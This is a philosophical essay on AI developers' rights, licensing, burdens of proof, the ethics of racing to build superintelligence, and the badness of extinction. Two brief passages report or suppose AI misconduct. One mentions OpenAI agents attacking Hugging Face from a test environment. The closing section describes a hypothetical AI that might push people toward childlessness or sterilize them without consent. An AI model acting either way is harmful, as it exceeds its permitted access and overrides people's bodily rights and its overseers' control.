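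Free expression matters to listeners as well as speakers, and a state that can license speech can silence its critics. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said the program was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish both it and the academic paper describing it, though they later changed their minds about the paper. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government objected that code also makes computers do things, but the majority held that code doesn't lose its protection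 as speech just because it has some function.

The ruling no longer has legal force because the full court withdrew it four months later, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code.

This protection is harder to extend to a trained AI model, which consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Any competent programmer could follow Snuffle's source code, which filled less than four printed pages, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Weights are closer to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and the majority in *Bernstein* expressed no opinion on object code. The majority also mentioned David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in protest, to show that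 an act can be both functional and expressive. But O'Brien lost his case because the government had a reason to protect draft cards that was unrelated to his message. A law against training dangerous models could also have a reason unrelated to expression.

A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot's maker after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that words are speech only if a human intends to express something by them, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The digital-rights group EFF replies in *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) that outputs can reflect the choices of makers and users, and that the government could ban chatbots that criticize it if outputs were unprotected. In May 2025 the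 judge, Anne Conway, said she was "not prepared" to call the outputs speech at that stage, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive them, WUFT (2025) reported. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, as *The Listener’s First Amendment* notes. A Georgia state court was more receptive to treating outputs as speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*.

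Even if every AI output were protected speech, it would not follow that developers have a right to build any machine that produces such output. Newspapers have a right to print, but they still need a building permit for a printing plant. The majority in *Bernstein* accepted that such permits involve little danger of censorship. It objected to licences that officials could refuse at their discretion, without firm deadlines or review by a court. An AI safety licence with clear criteria, deadlines and appeals would avoid most of this objection.

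### Where a freedom ends

Leslie Zellers, a lawyer who criticizes the right-to-compute bills, told Route Fifty that "your right ends when someone else's right begins". Philosophers who agree with her think that rights, correctly described, never conflict. On their view, if the farmer has a claim-right against a 1% risk of death, the developer has no liberty to impose that risk. Their rights don't need to be weighed against each other, and a developer forced to stop loses nothing it was entitled to.

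On this no-conflict account, it is hard to determine where the farmer's claim begins. She presumably has no claim against a stranger's making toast, partly because people have a strong interest in using their kitchens. Drawing the boundary therefore requires comparing the parties' interests, so the account moves the weighing to an earlier stage rather than avoiding it.

On the weighing account, both rights hold and the more stringent one prevails. Thomson held that a claim is more stringent the worse things would be for its holder if someone infringed it. Suppose a ban would force an engineer out of a job she loves but leave her free to do other research. If we measure the farmer's claim by her expected loss, the farmer loses about five months of life at *p* = 1%, which most people would think more important than the engineer's choice of job. At one in a million, the farmer loses 21 minutes,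 and the engineer has the more stringent claim. The engineer still has a right when the farmer's claim prevails, so the state might owe her retraining or some other compensation.

A developer could also claim a right against interference, even if it has no liberty to build. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that people sometimes have a right to do wrong. A lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and gives nothing to charity may act badly, but nobody may stop him. Waldron's argument helps the developer very little, because the lottery winner endangers nobody.

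### Two kinds of mistake

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren weighed the risk of wrongly ruling against either side. *U.S. v. The Progressive* quotes him as saying that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but that after a mistaken ruling against the government "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot". He forbade publication, although EBSCO notes that he admitted building a bomb also takes large industrial facilities and teams of scientists.

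By his comparison, the state should forbid a project when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or *q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *q* is the probability that the project is too dangerous to allow, *B* is the harm done by wrongly allowing it and *C* is the harm done by wrongly forbidding it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the state needs to show that the project is more likely than not to be too dangerous. If wrongly allowing it is 99 times as bad, any probability above 1% is enough.

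A large enough *B* would justify banning almost anything that someone imagines could end the world, and *The Progressive* shows why this is worrying. The government gave up within a day after another Wisconsin newspaper printed much the same information, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. An appeals court dismissed the case in October, the article came out in November, and no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The government had also relied on a theory that Goodale (1979) called unique in *‘Born Classified’*, under which it didn't need to show that anyone had classified the information.

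American courts normally require strong proof of harm before they stop a publication. The majority in *Bernstein* cited a test under which the government must prove that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Under that test, a developer whose project had a 1% chance of killing everyone would always win, because the project would probably harm nobody. The test makes sense for articles, because readers can answer a bad one and most dangerous ones do damage only if other people act on them, but it makes little sense for a machine that could do the damage itself.

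If nobody knows *p*, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what. Suppose, as in the earlier example, there is a 90% chance that *p* is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 10%. A state that has to prove danger on the balance of probabilities will lose, and so will a developer that has to prove safety with 95% confidence.

On the no-conflict account, the developer should usually have to show that its project is safe enough that no one has a claim against it, just as a hunter who sees something move in the bushes must make sure it is a deer before he shoots. Supporters of Montana's Act presume the opposite, that people are free until the state shows a need to restrict them. Barkley and Chinault, for example, object in *Right to compute explained* to making innovators get a "permission slip" from the government.

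On the weighing account, the state has to show a real danger, and the developer then has to show that its benefits and precautions justify that danger. Similarly, EU courts let authorities act to protect public health before scientists have fully established a risk, but not when the risk is purely hypothetical.

Developers also hold most of the evidence, including the models themselves and internal test results. So it is reasonable to give them at least the burden of producing evidence, which lawyers distinguish from the burden of persuading the court. Illinois did roughly this in July 2026. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, report dangerous incidents within 72 hours (24 if death or serious injury is imminent) and undergo a yearly outside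 audit. An industry group complained that the auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments.

### From studying to deploying

The burden should also depend on what the developer is doing. Someone who reads papers, proves theorems or experiments on small models endangers nobody directly, and the state should need overwhelming evidence to stop her. If she publishes a new algorithm, it harms people only if others choose to misuse it, and *Bernstein* offers good reasons to protect her. But publishing a powerful model's weights is closer to releasing the model, because anyone with enough computers can run it and nobody can take it back.

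Training a frontier model expresses no message and can itself endanger outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a law that applied only to public releases would not yet have applied. Deploying a model to millions of people is ordinary commercial conduct, and governments already require drug and airliner manufacturers to prove safety first. The developer should have to prove safety at both stages. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would instead protect "use, development, deployment, or possession" equally, though only against local governments and state agencies, not against the legislature.

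### The patients a ban would leave uncured

The most serious objection to this burden of proof comes from sick people. A ban could stop a developer from producing a cure for the woman with cancer, and she could say that the state was killing her. Rights theorists reply that killing is worse than failing to save, but the state would be doing more than failing to save her, because it would be stopping someone else from saving her. A man who stops someone else from throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer seems responsible for the swimmer's death.

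How long a delay the state could accept depends greatly on whether she is right. Suppose superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths, and a ban would delay it but remove a 1% risk of catastrophe. The expected deaths from that risk equal about sixteen months of ordinary deaths. If a death caused by the ban counts the same as one caused by the developer, the ban is worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than sixteen months. If the ban merely fails to help the patients, and killing is ten times as hard to justify as failing to help, the state could accept a delay of up to thirteen years. If the risk were one in a million, even the longer limit would be less than twelve hours.

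The better view is that blocking a rescue wrongs the victim only if the rescuer was permitted to carry it out. Philippa Foot imagined a driver who could reach five people in time to save them only by running over a man trapped on the road. Someone who stopped her would not wrong the five. But an officer who stopped every speeding ambulance would wrong the patients inside, because pedestrians must accept the small risk that ambulances impose. An AI project with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is like the ambulance, while one with a 10% chance is much closer to Foot's driver. We therefore can't use the claims of patients the AI might save to decide whether the developer may impose the risk, because blocking the project wrongs those patients only if the developer may impose it.

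American law gives patients even less. In 2007 a federal appeals court in Washington held that dying patients have no constitutional right to buy experimental drugs that regulators haven't approved. Many people think those patients should have won because they were risking only their own lives, but the woman with cancer would be asking a developer to risk everyone else's too. If the state refuses her, she still has a good claim to some help from the people it protects, just as Nozick's epileptic has a claim on those who ban him from driving. The people protected could pay for specialized medical AI that doesn't carry the same risk.

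## Building risky AI to forestall more reckless developers

A frontier developer could accept that the farmer has a claim-right against its project and still say that she is safer if it goes ahead. Other companies and states are also trying to build superintelligence, and some of them take less care. If the careful developer stopped, the farmer would still face the danger, but from these more reckless developers.

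### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic makes this argument openly. The constitution it wrote for its AI model, Claude, describes the company's strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, it is better to have the developers who care most about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that a careful company can get its competitors to follow its example by publishing its safety methods and attracting staff who admire its practices, and so could make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. He calls this a race to the top, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others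 build unsafe AI.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left a charitable foundation in 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character, concedes much more. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thinks cures and economic growth don't currently justify building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may build it instead. He would prefer to see everyone stopped. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself in an interview, said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he were only unsure what it wanted, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade others to act or just make them laugh.

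Anthropic's policy moved in the same direction in 2026. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company used to promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. In Version 3.0, in force since February, it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and proposed three steps. Anthropic committed itself to only one of them, giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The other two require agreement among companies or governments.

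In November Anthropic went a little further. It put off training its next model by at least six weeks and promised not to use any new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he describes these voluntary measures as experiments and says self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

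In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hardly worth commenting on. He calculates that if Anthropic is six models away from losing control, waiting 14 days for each would give humanity 84 more days. He objects even more to the conditions Amodei attaches to longer waits. He says anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, "and do so unconditionally".

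### Fewer violations or cleaner hands

Suppose a rival working alone has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a safer firm is deciding whether to enter the race. The table shows two ways this could turn out. Each developer's share of the risk is the chance that its own system is the one that kills everyone, so the shares add up to the total risk.

| | Safer firm's share | Rival's share | Total risk |
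|---|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 0 | 20 points | 20% |
| Firm enters and the rival becomes less dangerous | 6 points | 8 points | 14% |
| Firm enters and the race speeds up | 6 points | 18 points | 24% |

Amodei dislikes comparisons between AI and dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build AI. The second row of the table accounts for this. The rival's share falls there because the safer firm sometimes builds AI first and because the rival copies some of its precautions. Expected deaths are then 492 million lower than if the safer firm had stayed out, and a consequentialist needs no other fact to conclude that the firm should build.

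Even the second row is a problem for anyone who believes in side constraints. The firm would impose a 6% risk of death on people who never agreed to it, to take 12 points off the risk that somebody else imposes. Under what Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize violations of rights, the firm should enter. But if the right is a side constraint, the firm is like the man who may not steal a third bicycle to prevent two thefts. It would have to stay out, and the rival would be responsible for its own 20 points of risk.

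Häggström's principle could require the firm to make the destruction of the world less likely, or to avoid being the one that destroys it. On the first reading, the firm should enter, because staying out raises the risk from 14% to 20%. On the second, it should stay out. Häggström would probably dispute these numbers before choosing between the two readings.

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), asks how it can be rational to forbid an act that would reduce the total number of such acts. If killing is so terrible that nobody may do it, it seems strange to forbid one killing that would prevent five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Scheffler thinks people may sometimes put their own lives and projects ahead of bringing about the best outcome, so his view could allow an engineer to refuse to join the AI race. But he finds no good rationale for forbidding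 people to bring about the best outcome.

Frances Kamm replies that constraints express a status that everyone has. If a doctor may not kill one patient to stop a murderer from killing five others, each of us is more inviolable than if the doctor were permitted to do so. The five have this status even if they are killed, because the murderer wrongs them and nobody was permitted to kill them. Shelly Kagan objects that people would also gain in status if others were allowed to do more to save them. Kamm's answer shows that a constraint need not be irrational, but someone about to be murdered may well care more about being saved than about being inviolable.

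### When the endangered are also the protected

Kamm's doctor kills one person to benefit others, whereas the safer firm in the second row endangers the same people it protects. It exposes each of them to 6 percentage points of risk but spares them 12 points of risk from its rival. For someone with 40 years left, this net reduction adds 2.4 years of life expectancy.

Even an ordinary hazard that improves everyone's chance of survival can sacrifice some people for others. Suppose a clean factory displaces most of a dirty one's production and lowers each person's independent risk of death from 20% to 14%. Some of the people the clean factory kills would have survived the dirty one, and they die as part of an arrangement that saves others. With extinction, nobody is sacrificed to save others, because either everyone lives or everyone dies. The AI firm might still kill people who would otherwise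 have lived, if its rival's system would have turned out harmless. But it would kill everyone, so nobody would have gained at their expense.

The constraint against harming people looks much weaker in such cases. A man sees a gunman aiming at a woman wearing headphones, so he shoves her out of the way and breaks her wrist. A rule against the shove would spare her the broken wrist but leave her in the gunman's aim. The shove doesn't treat her as someone others may sacrifice, so Kamm's reason for the constraint doesn't apply.

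The case would be different if the woman had seen the gunman and told her rescuer not to touch her. People have some authority over what others do to them, even for their own good, and AI companies have had years to ask them what they want. If the companies offered only a choice between a 14% risk and a 20% risk, nearly everyone would take 14%. But most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was safe. Similarly, the rescuer has little excuse for breaking the woman's wrist if he could have knocked the gun out of the gunman's hand. A narrower constraint therefore still applies in the second row. The firm may not pick the lesser of two dangers on everyone's behalf while it neglects a real chance of avoiding both.

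Christa Johnson's *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) considers a variation in which the later killings would be the agent's own. Suppose a woman can avoid killing five people tomorrow only by killing one today. Saying that each person must answer for her own acts doesn't help, since she would have to answer for the killing either way.

AI companies reason similarly when they hurry now so that they can be careful later. Suppose a firm rushes out a model with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the lead this gives it cuts the risk from its later superintelligence from 9% to 5%. The firm would impose a total risk of about 6% instead of 9%. But it could also decide not to launch the later system, so it can't take that launch as given, as it may have to take a rival's plans. Similarly, a burglar can't excuse robbing one house tonight by saying that he would otherwise rob five tomorrow.

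### When entry speeds up the race

The case for entering depends on how far the rival's share of the risk falls. The safer firm will attract investors, train engineers who later work elsewhere and give the rival a reason to hurry. If the rival's share falls only to 18 points, the total risk rises to 24%, or 328 million more expected deaths than if the firm had stayed out. Everyone the firm wanted to protect is then in greater danger, as is everyone else, so neither a consequentialist nor a rights theorist can defend its entry as a way of making people safer.

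The firm adds 6 percentage points of risk, so to avoid raising the total it has to cut the rival's risk by at least 30%, from 20% to 14%. If it can't tell which of the two outcomes its entry will produce, the expected risk in percent is 14*q* + 24(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of the better one. This is below 20% only if *q* is above 40%. Someone who gives a risk the firm imposes twice the weight of one it fails to prevent will see no gain even in the better outcome, because 2 × 6 + 8 = 20. I would not give imposed risks double weight where the same people bear both risks, for the reason that makes the shove permissible, but anyone who does will tell the firm to stay out.

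Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that his race to the top works best for the company in the lead. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy draws its competitors into both a race to superintelligence and a race to better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A leader that speeds up this way puts more pressure on the companies behind it.

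### Testing the lesser-evil defence

Even if a constraint applies, the firm can claim a lesser-evil justification, which permits someone to infringe a right to prevent a much greater harm. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated when that is the only way to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and extinction surely qualifies. For example, firefighters may burn down a farmer's barn to keep a wildfire from reaching a village, but only if the village is worth far more than the barn and there is no gentler way to stop the fire. Their justification is much weaker if they helped to start it.

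The firm prevents only twice as much risk as it imposes. Few people would let firefighters burn one family's barn to save two barns belonging to others. But if one family owned all three barns, it would probably thank the firefighters, and the AI case is closer to this second example.

The requirement that there be no gentler way is harder to meet. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a dispute about this by attacking what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined it as the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). Alexander also wants a global pause, but he expects it to fail and fears that careless companies will then decide what happens if the careful ones have already left. Mowshowitz accepts that a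 global pause probably won't happen, but thinks people who quit and raise the alarm usually improve the odds either way.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. A company could stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Suppose, roughly, that a general pause would cut the total risk to 2%, and that the company's stopping would bring one about with probability *a*. If the company stops for good, the expected risk is 2*a* + 20(1 − *a*) percent, which is below the 14% from racing only if *a* is above 1/3. If it is ready to resume, and the lost time would raise the risk from 14% to 15%, the expected risk is 2*a* + 15(1 − *a*) percent, so stopping is safer than racing whenever *a* is above 1/13.

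A firm that has never tried a conditional pause can't easily claim it had no gentler option, even if it thinks such a pause would probably fail. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following suit, which companies are not used to doing. The firm could also lobby for a law or a treaty. Some would add the use of force against the reckless rival to these options.

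A firm that helped to speed up the AI race can't excuse its work by calling the race an emergency it had no part in causing. It may still be right to keep building, just as a repentant arsonist should help the firefighters. But it owes people more than an innocent rescuer would, and it should accept more risk to its own business to put things right.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Developers often argue more simply that the AI will exist whatever they do. Taken alone, this shows only that building it makes things no worse. A man who sells a gun to a known murderer isn't excused because the shop next door would have sold him one. Carlsmith warns against the version in which developers say that others will build AI anyway and that they themselves want to be part of the action.

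Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he abhors. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it more zealously. Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept, but would overlook the important idea that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does.

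George has a better excuse than an AI company because he could slow weapons development by doing his job half-heartedly. A frontier developer has little influence over its rivals unless its models are about as good as theirs, so it has to do the dangerous work well. The comparison fits some of its employees better, especially those who test models for dangers that a more ambitious colleague would overlook.

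Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that people must count their fraction of a harm even if it is too small to notice. If ten AI companies each bring superintelligence forward by five weeks, safety researchers lose almost a year, though each company can truthfully say it made little difference.

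Glover also questioned the opposite attitude, which he took from Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. Someone who always follows it may avoid doing wrong himself but leave other people worse off. If the second row of the table is accurate, a firm that stays out for reasons of conscience leaves every person on Earth 6 percentage points more likely to die.

But rivals can all believe they are in the second row. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares Alexander's fallback plan, in which careful companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safe, with a cruder call for America to win. He thinks the two plans are almost the same, since each side considers itself the good one and speeds up to stay ahead of the bad. His objection is close to the universal-law test. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply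 that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. That answers the charge that he wants a race, but he doesn't explain how a company could find out whether it is one of the careful ones.

### Evidence about racing

The most useful evidence would show what rivals would have done without the safer firm. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but he notes that anyone who imagines that world must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing in it. Anthropic's existence may have sped up AI development very little if they would be building the same systems at a competitor, but it has done more harm if many of them would be doing safety research or writing laws.

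Rivals' reactions are easier to observe. Anthropic offered outside evaluators access similar to employees', and OpenAI then made the same commitment, which supports Amodei's theory. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully provided this access. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. One careless release could therefore make a second developer more dangerous, and a careful firm helps only if it makes such releases rarer.

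Pauses are small tests of whether other developers will follow a leader who slows down. It would be evidence that they will if some of Anthropic's competitors postponed their own training during its six-week delay, and evidence against if they used the time to catch up. But a rival might not change its plans for such a short delay, so a longer pause, announced in advance with the conditions for ending it, would provide better evidence.

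The firm's own 6 points also need checking. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so its managers and many of its staff would lose a lot of money if they concluded that it should leave the race. Outsiders with access to the models should estimate Anthropic's share of the risk and use the same method for its rivals.

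The premise can also stop being true after a project has started. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would otherwise be the only one with an atomic bomb. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. A developer that justifies its work by its rivals' recklessness should say beforehand what findings about them would lead it to stop.

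## The generations that extinction would prevent

The arguments about who should build first counted only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, and many people think this is the worst thing about it. Rights theorists have trouble agreeing, because a right needs a holder, and someone who never exists can't hold a right or be made worse off. If an AI project kills all 8.2 billion living people, it infringes 8.2 billion rights to life, whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another century or another billion years.

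### Two wars

Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Derek Parfit*, he thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was bigger, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and humanity might then continue for millions of years.

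With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.12 billion people and leave 82 million alive. A rights theorist who counts infringements will therefore think killing everyone is about 1% worse. Mogensen explains why this seems to miss something in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many horribly and too soon, but other people will outlive them.

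The same thing happens in the running example, where one AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and another has a 1.01% chance of killing a random 99% of people. Each person's risk of death is almost exactly 1% under both, so nobody has a stronger complaint about her own risk under the first. But a longtermist who counted 10¹⁶ possible future people would consider the first project more than a million times worse.

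Some theories are even less sensitive to numbers. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro discusses John Taurek's view that there is no more reason to save many people than to save a few. Some of its defenders would settle such choices with a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. If a rescuer could stop only one of two disasters, one that would kill everyone and one that would kill half of humanity, the lottery would have a one-in-three chance of letting everyone die.

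*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes *going* extinct, the process in which people die out, from *being* extinct, the state that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, the state is also bad, for example because nobody will finish what earlier generations began. On both kinds of view, a disaster gets steadily worse as its death toll approaches 100%. At 100%, the badness levels off on equivalence views but jumps on further-loss views.

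Torres holds a qualified equivalence view, but thinks that going extinct could be worse than the deaths alone would make it. In ordinary disasters, people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. They would lose that comfort if they knew it was. This would make a slow extinction worse, but not one in which an AI killed everyone in an instant.

A theory that relies only on the rights of the living implies an equivalence view. This does little to weaken the case against a violent AI catastrophe, because the rights of the living are enough to condemn one, but it matters more if humanity goes extinct without anyone being killed.

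### Harm to people not yet born

Future people who will actually exist have a much stronger claim to rights than people who never will. Parfit (1983), in *The Further Future*, says he would be to blame if he left a man-trap on his land and it maimed a five-year-old ten years later. The child didn't exist when he left the trap, but she exists when it injures her. Similarly, suppose a developer releases an AI system that behaves well for 30 years and then kills everyone. At four births a second, well over three billion of the victims would have been born after the release, and they would have the same right to life as their parents.

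Parfit also raised a difficulty for this reasoning, known as the non-identity problem. In his example, a community chooses a cheap but risky way of producing energy and enjoys a higher standard of living for two centuries, until the policy causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The choice also affects whom people meet and when they have children, so none of the victims would have been born under the safe policy. If their lives are worth living, the risky policy isn't worse for any of them. Advanced AI would change people's jobs, homes and marriages at least as much, so its victims a century from now probably couldn't say that they would have been better off without it.

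In a later talk, Parfit defended the No-Difference view, which holds that killing these people would be just as bad and just as wrong even though it would be worse for no one. This view condemns the risky policy, but no longer because of what the policy took from its victims.

Kumar argued in 2018 that contractualists can still say the victims are wronged. They judge a principle from general standpoints, such as that of a person living near buried nuclear waste, without needing to know who that person will be. A driver who speeds past a child wrongs her without knowing her name, and a community that buries waste carelessly wrongs whoever later lives above it. Parfit had suggested that someone glad to be alive would waive her right against the choice that led to her birth. Kumar replied that her lack of regret doesn't make the choice permissible, because it still showed too little concern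 for people in her position.

A critic can object that a complaint is hardly personal if it belongs to a position and not to the particular person in it. Kumar's best answer is that a real person eventually occupies the position and can blame those who endangered her. But this answer doesn't help with extinction, since nobody occupies the position of a person who was prevented from existing. Later generations are either never born, because the AI project killed everyone, or born unharmed. Kumar's account therefore protects the descendants whom an AI might injure, but not those whose births it might prevent.

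### What the living would lose

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues, as a contractualist, that causing or allowing extinction is wrong only because of its effects on people who exist, such as pain, early death and despair. On her view, if everyone freely chose not to have children, and this harmed nobody against their will, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this choice.

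Parfit (2017) calls principles with this implication "deeply mistaken". He thinks it would probably be very much worse if we had no successors, given what they could achieve in the next million or billion years. In a passage that Torres quotes, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick went further and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Finneron-Burns can reply that an outcome may be worse without anyone being wronged. A more troublesome problem is that her account makes the wrongness of extinction depend on how much the living would mind, so a last generation that was happy about it would have no complaint.

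Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to expect that they would mind a great deal. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now care about, such as searching for a cure for cancer, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their lives. A passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* summarizes his conclusion that humanity's imminent disappearance is a far greater threat to people's ability to value other things than the prospect of their own deaths.

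This gives living people a complaint that doesn't depend on the rights of the unborn. If a developer's product made everyone infertile, a childless woman of 80 could object that it had made her life's work pointless. But she would have to know about the infertility to despair over it, and if an AI killed everyone in their sleep, nobody would have time to despair. Scheffler's defenders could say that her work would fail whether or not she knew, just as a slander can damage a person who never hears it.

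Even then, the argument mostly concerns the near future. People already know that humanity will end some day, and they still plant trees. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening extinction. Scheffler's argument therefore implies that killing everyone is worse than killing 99%, but by much less than Parfit thought.

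Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard look for the right-holders in the past instead. On their view, as described in *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024), letting humanity end would wrong people who made grave sacrifices for later generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the later generations exist. Since the people who made the sacrifices did exist, this avoids the problem of the missing right-holder. But a man who plants an orchard for his great-grandchildren doesn't oblige his granddaughter to have children. His sacrifice gives her a reason to value the orchard, and perhaps to keep others from burning it down. A reckless AI developer would be doing something closer to burning the orchard than to declining to have children.

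### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that people respond properly to this value by trying to sustain humanity into the future. He doesn't look for a right-holder, and he contrasts his view with the idea that people should maximize the number of happy lives. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, illustrates the contrast with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can want to preserve without wanting a second one. Someone who agrees with Frick can likewise want humanity to last for a long time without wanting the population to grow. But she adds that humanity is more like a forest than a statue, because a forest survives only if new trees replace the old ones, and that it is unclear how many trees make a forest.

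Fanciullo objects that Frick has no plausible account of how humanity's value combines with people's welfare. Suppose everyone in the future will have a life just short of worth living. Frick would presumably prefer extinction. If the lives were improved one at a time until all of them were barely worth living, he would presumably prefer survival. Just before the good lives balance the bad ones, total welfare is still slightly negative, and any extra value humanity has could make survival preferable. People would then have reason to keep creating generations whose lives were bad overall. Frick could say that humanity's value counts only when people's lives are good enough, but Fanciullo thinks such a restriction would be arbitrary.

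That objection has little force in the AI case if later generations would mostly have had good lives. The bigger difficulty for a theory of rights is that humanity's value gives a developer a reason not to risk extinction but doesn't identify anyone whom the developer would wrong. It could also conflict with people's rights. If humanity's survival mattered enough, a government might cite it to justify forcing women to have children. A rights theorist can accept the value Frick describes as an extra reason against risking extinction while denying that it could ever justify such a policy.

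### Extinction without killing

D’Alessandro asks what a powerful AI might do if it followed ordinary deontological principles. Many deontologists think harming people is much harder to justify than failing to benefit them. On this view, having a child is wrong unless her pleasures will greatly exceed her pains, because creating her causes her to have both. Remaining childless violates nobody's rights. An AI that accepted this reasoning might try to persuade people to stop having children, and D’Alessandro thinks it might even consider painless mass sterilization permissible. He concludes that advanced AI governed by standard versions of deontology "need not be especially safe".

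A theory with firm rights over one's own body would rule out more than this suggests. Even if painless, killing someone infringes her right to life, and sterilizing her without consent infringes her right to control her body. D'Alessandro points out that an AI might commit these wrongs to keep people from using it later to create vast numbers of beings who would suffer. Side constraints forbid this kind of trade, though he cites several philosophers who think an agent should commit a few violations now to avoid committing more later.

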